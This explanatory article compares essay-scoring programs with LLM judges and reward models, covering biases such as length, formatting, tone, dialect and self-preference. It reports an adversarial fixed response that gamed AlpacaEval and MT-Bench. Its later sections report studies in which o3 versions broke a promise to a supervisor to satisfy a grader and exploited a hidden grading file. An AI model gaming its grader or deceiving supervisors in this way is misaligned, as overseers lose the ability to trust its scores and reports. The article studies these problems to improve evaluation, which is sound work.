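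Rewording the instructions can also change how harshly a model grades. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric without changing its meaning, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient changed considerably, though it stayed much the same for the Portuguese rubric. A school that edits its instructions therefore needs to measure again how harshly its model grades.

Asking for each trait's score in a separate request is more promising. In one study, doing this with six cheaper models roughly halved the halo effect, in which one overall impression affects all of an essay's trait scores. Separate requests might therefore stop poor grammar from lowering a student's score for ideas, but the study did not test that directly.

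Developers who fine-tune a model can instead rebalance its training data. This has narrowed the gap between English learners and other students, but a narrower gap does not necessarily mean fairer scores. Adding more essays in a dialect would not help if human raters had marked those essays down for the dialect.

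## What does this evidence imply for language models that judge other models?

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and these judges share some of the weaknesses of essay graders. Many give higher scores to their own model's answers, or to formatted text over the same content in plain prose, although the newest ones penalise padding instead of rewarding it. Judges are accurate enough for many comparisons between finished models. They are riskier as a source of training rewards, because training can exploit a judge's errors much more thoroughly than a student can.

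### How developers use judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate or compare other models' answers, much like an essay grader given only a rubric. It may score an answer, choose the better of two, or decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The main attraction is again the low cost. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that five LLM judges from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons.

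Judges are used to rank models and to test their behaviour. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. *CAREBench* (2026) uses a panel of judges to measure how often models give unacceptable answers in tests of child safety.

A reward model supplies scores for training and resembles a fine-tuned essay scorer. People first choose the better of two answers to the same request (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025, *Rejected Dialects*). The reward model learns from many such choices to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train another language model to give answers that score highly. They also increasingly use judges with rubrics to supply training rewards, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026).

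### Length

Early judge models often preferred longer answers, so developers could raise their models' AlpacaEval rankings by making the answers longer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) was among the first papers to describe this bias.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced a correction for answer length. It uses a statistical model to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the language model being tested and the difference in length, then estimates how often the tested model would win if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

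The correction did not completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when it was asked for shorter or longer answers. Some of that change may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

Lukassen and colleagues tested padding directly, using pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions in which one answer was clearer than the other. They had a language model lengthen one answer with redundant phrases, then counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number that changed when they repeated the same request. When they padded the less clear answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 16 verdicts in 100, mostly in favour of the padded answer, while the five judges from 2026 changed at most 3. When they padded the clearer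 answer, the 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100.

These newer judges therefore penalize padding, even though they were instructed to ignore length. The penalty is partly fair, because padding can make a clear answer harder to follow.

Longer answers can still do better when the extra text adds something. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Completeness was one of the five criteria, so this result doesn't show that padding would have helped.

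### Formatting and tone

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. The difference was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o.

Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap suggests that developers could raise a model's scores by changing the layout of its answers, much as students could raise their e-rater scores by following a five-paragraph plan.

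Emotional tone had a large effect on the newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, nearly always because the better answer had become emotional. One angry answer to a simple arithmetic question included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Many people would also prefer a calmer answer, and the rewriting may have reduced clarity, so only part of this effect may be bias.

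### Answers with no content

BABEL's nonsense essays fooled e-rater, and a deliberate attack fooled LLM judges even more completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a single fixed response, submitted for every instruction, on two benchmarks that use LLM judges. The response achieved an 86.5 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval, even after correction for length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

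The researchers designed the response to cheat, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary models had earned high scores with empty answers. Newer models have also since replaced the judges the researchers tested. But there is some sign that the weakness remains. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 study of clinical answers in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

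### Dialect

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. After a program converted the requests and answers into African American English, the models chose the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 became less accurate, 12 of them significantly.

Some of the new errors concerned safety. One reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that included a PIN. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to behave less safely with people who write in the dialect.

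The reward models also gave lower scores to the converted answers than to the originals. This preference was much less consistent when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six reward models significantly preferred the standard English versions, nine preferred the African American English ones and two showed no significant preference. However, these texts were mostly social media posts without a request, whereas reward models usually score responses to requests. The program that converted the answers also changed spellings to imitate pronunciation, and readers had rated the naturalness of such text at only 3 out of 5, so some of the penalty may be for odd spelling.

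Preferring standard English in a chatbot's answers also differs from penalising dialect in a student's essay. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. It is harder to defend a model that fails to recognise a good answer when the user writes in dialect.

### Viewpoints

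Reward models can also favour one side of a political question, as Fulay and colleagues found in all three that they tested. When the researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements, the models also scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases, even though the training data contained no openly political material. The larger models usually had a stronger preference.

Training on such scores could move a chatbot's answers in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues suggest that reward models may explain part of the left lean that other researchers have found in chatbots, but they did not train a chatbot to test this.

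Judges with different political leanings can still agree when they classify answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges whose own answers ranged from relatively left-leaning to relatively right-leaning. They agreed closely on the political lean of other models' answers, with kappa values between 0.84 and 0.91. This doesn't show whether the judges would give the same score to equally good arguments from both sides.

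### Preference for a model's own answers

A model acting as a judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good. To separate quality from bias, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other models gave that answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

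The judges did not see which model had written each answer. Showing them the names reduced the preference slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names is not an effective safeguard. As in studies of human raters, the standard of comparison is uncertain, because the other seven judges could be wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed a review by doctors that could help settle this.

The preference can extend to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four older model families compare answers from all four. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win:

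| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

With the answers held constant, the Qwen and Yi judges had the same bias of 7.6 points towards their own family's answers. Without this control, the comparison would have been misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over other families' answers by 16 points, while the Yi judge showed almost no preference for Yi's. The bias also remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality.

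The judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. They could predict this text more easily, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. This kind of statistical analysis cannot establish that predictability caused the preference.

Pombal and colleagues avoided the yardstick problem by using tasks that a program could check. On a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. On a test of simple instructions, such as using no commas, only two of 12 judges showed a significant preference for their own output.

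### Selecting answers by a judge's score

An invented example shows how a small bias grows when developers select or train on a judge's scores. Suppose a judge's score *S* is the answer's quality *Q* plus half its length *L*:

$$S = Q + 0.5L$$

Quality and length are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. For an answer with a given score, the expected quality and length are

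$$E[Q \mid S] = \frac{1}{1.25}\,S \qquad E[L \mid S] = \frac{0.5}{1.25}\,S$$

An answer that scores 2.5 therefore has an expected quality of 2.0 and an expected length of 1.0, so the judge overrates such answers by 0.5 points on average because of their length. Selecting one is still a good way to find a high-quality answer, since only about one answer in 80 would score that high.

Unlike selection, training can produce answers that differ from the original ones. If making answers longer is much easier than making them better, training may raise the score through length alone. The last row assumes that each extra unit of length also lowers quality by 0.2, because readers have to search through more text.

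| Answer | Quality | Length | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from the original answers | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| After training adds 4 units of length | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, if length harms quality | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the judge's score rises by 1.2 points while quality falls by 0.8. A developer who looked only at the score would think the model had improved.

Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with quality among the original answers, which looks excellent. Similarly, the DeBERTa essay scorer's high QWK did not reveal its weakness for repeated essays.

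### Models that follow the grader's preferences

In the example, training makes the model's output longer even though the model has no information about the judge. Some models also use what they have learned about how a grader works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training.

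The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
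|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Both copies had the same original training, so the difference between them comes from the documents. The results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because that model received safety training.

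The nearest parallel in essay scoring is a student who learns what the program counts and writes to satisfy it, as Lazare did with Edgenuity's keywords. The student gains one undeserved mark, but a model that learns to follow its grader may behave differently wherever it doesn't detect one. It could also pass a safety test merely because it has learned what the test rewards.

### Differences from essay scoring

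Evidence that few students game a scoring program gives little reassurance that a language model won't learn to game a judge during training. A student usually submits an essay once and may never learn how the program scored it, whereas a model in training has its answers scored continually and is adjusted after each batch. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias toward length or formatting pushes the model in the same direction every time.

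Unlike essays in a writing test, many tasks for language models have answers that a program can check. The program can run code or compare a number with the correct result, so wording and dialect matter less. The check still has to cover the whole task. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 found a hidden grading file and added an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked for it.

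Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one, which largely removes the problem of severity. But a judge may favour an answer because it comes first or second. Swapping the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference in comparisons than with rubrics.

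Essay tests often use human raters as a safeguard, as on the GRE and in Texas. But when a language model judges another model's answers during training, its scores can change that model without anyone reading the answers.

### Checks that carry over from essay scoring

Developers can audit judges by group, as testing organisations do with students. They could group answers by the dialect the user writes in or by the model family that produced them. Awuni and colleagues' comparison is an audit of this kind, and it avoids mistaking a difference in quality for bias.

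Matched rewrites also work well if researchers change the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. Lukassen and colleagues showed why with decision models, a cheaper type of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66 to 81 per cent, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41 per cent. The judges were avoiding the citation, which would look like skill if the test added it only to worse answers.

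Developers have to collect fresh human ratings, because training can produce kinds of answers that did not exist when they first tested the judge. In the invented example, people who read the new, longer answers would notice that quality had not risen with the score. Each answer also needs more than one rater, because the two people whose ratings Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

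Check scoring can also work for language models that judge other models if a second judge or a person reviews uncertain verdicts. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. However, adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. High confidence did not guarantee a reliable score in Texas's automated scoring either.

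A second language model is a weaker check than a person, because it may make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judge models from different families reduced self-preference without removing it.

### When a judge is good enough

The case for LLM judges is that human judges also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that strong LLM judges matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts matched each other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found agreement of 79 to 85 per cent for 21 judges on the same kind of comparison.

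Norman and colleagues consider these percentages misleading because kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties probably explain part of that difference, since the percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them. If there were no ties and wins were split evenly between the two answers, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

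When one answer is objectively correct, the result depends much more on which model is judging. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, a GPT-4o judge first chose correctly 57 per cent of the time. When Norman and colleagues tested models on the same collection, GPT-4o scored 67 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on the preference comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96 per cent, compared with 85. The procedure matters, since GPT-4o's two JudgeBench scores differ by 10 points, but the choice of model made a larger difference of 29 points.

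A biased judge can also be good enough when the models differ clearly or when several judges do the scoring. *CAREBench* found no strong sign of self-preference, and its comparisons between models were stable across judges. Ansari and colleagues' figures allow a similar check. The last column excludes each model's ranking of its own answers. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Average rank, all eight judges | Average rank without its own judgement |
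|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 4.71 |

Claude Opus 5 stays far ahead, and the two Qwen models, not shown, stay last. Only Sonnet 5 and Sol swap places, with Sonnet 5 moving ahead of Sol, which had led by just 0.09 places. A panel of eight is therefore reliable about the large differences here, even though every judge prefers its own answers.

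A single judge would be much less reliable. Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven models gave them an average of 4.7. If Sol's developer had used it as the only judge, Sol would have looked like one of the best models instead of a middling one.
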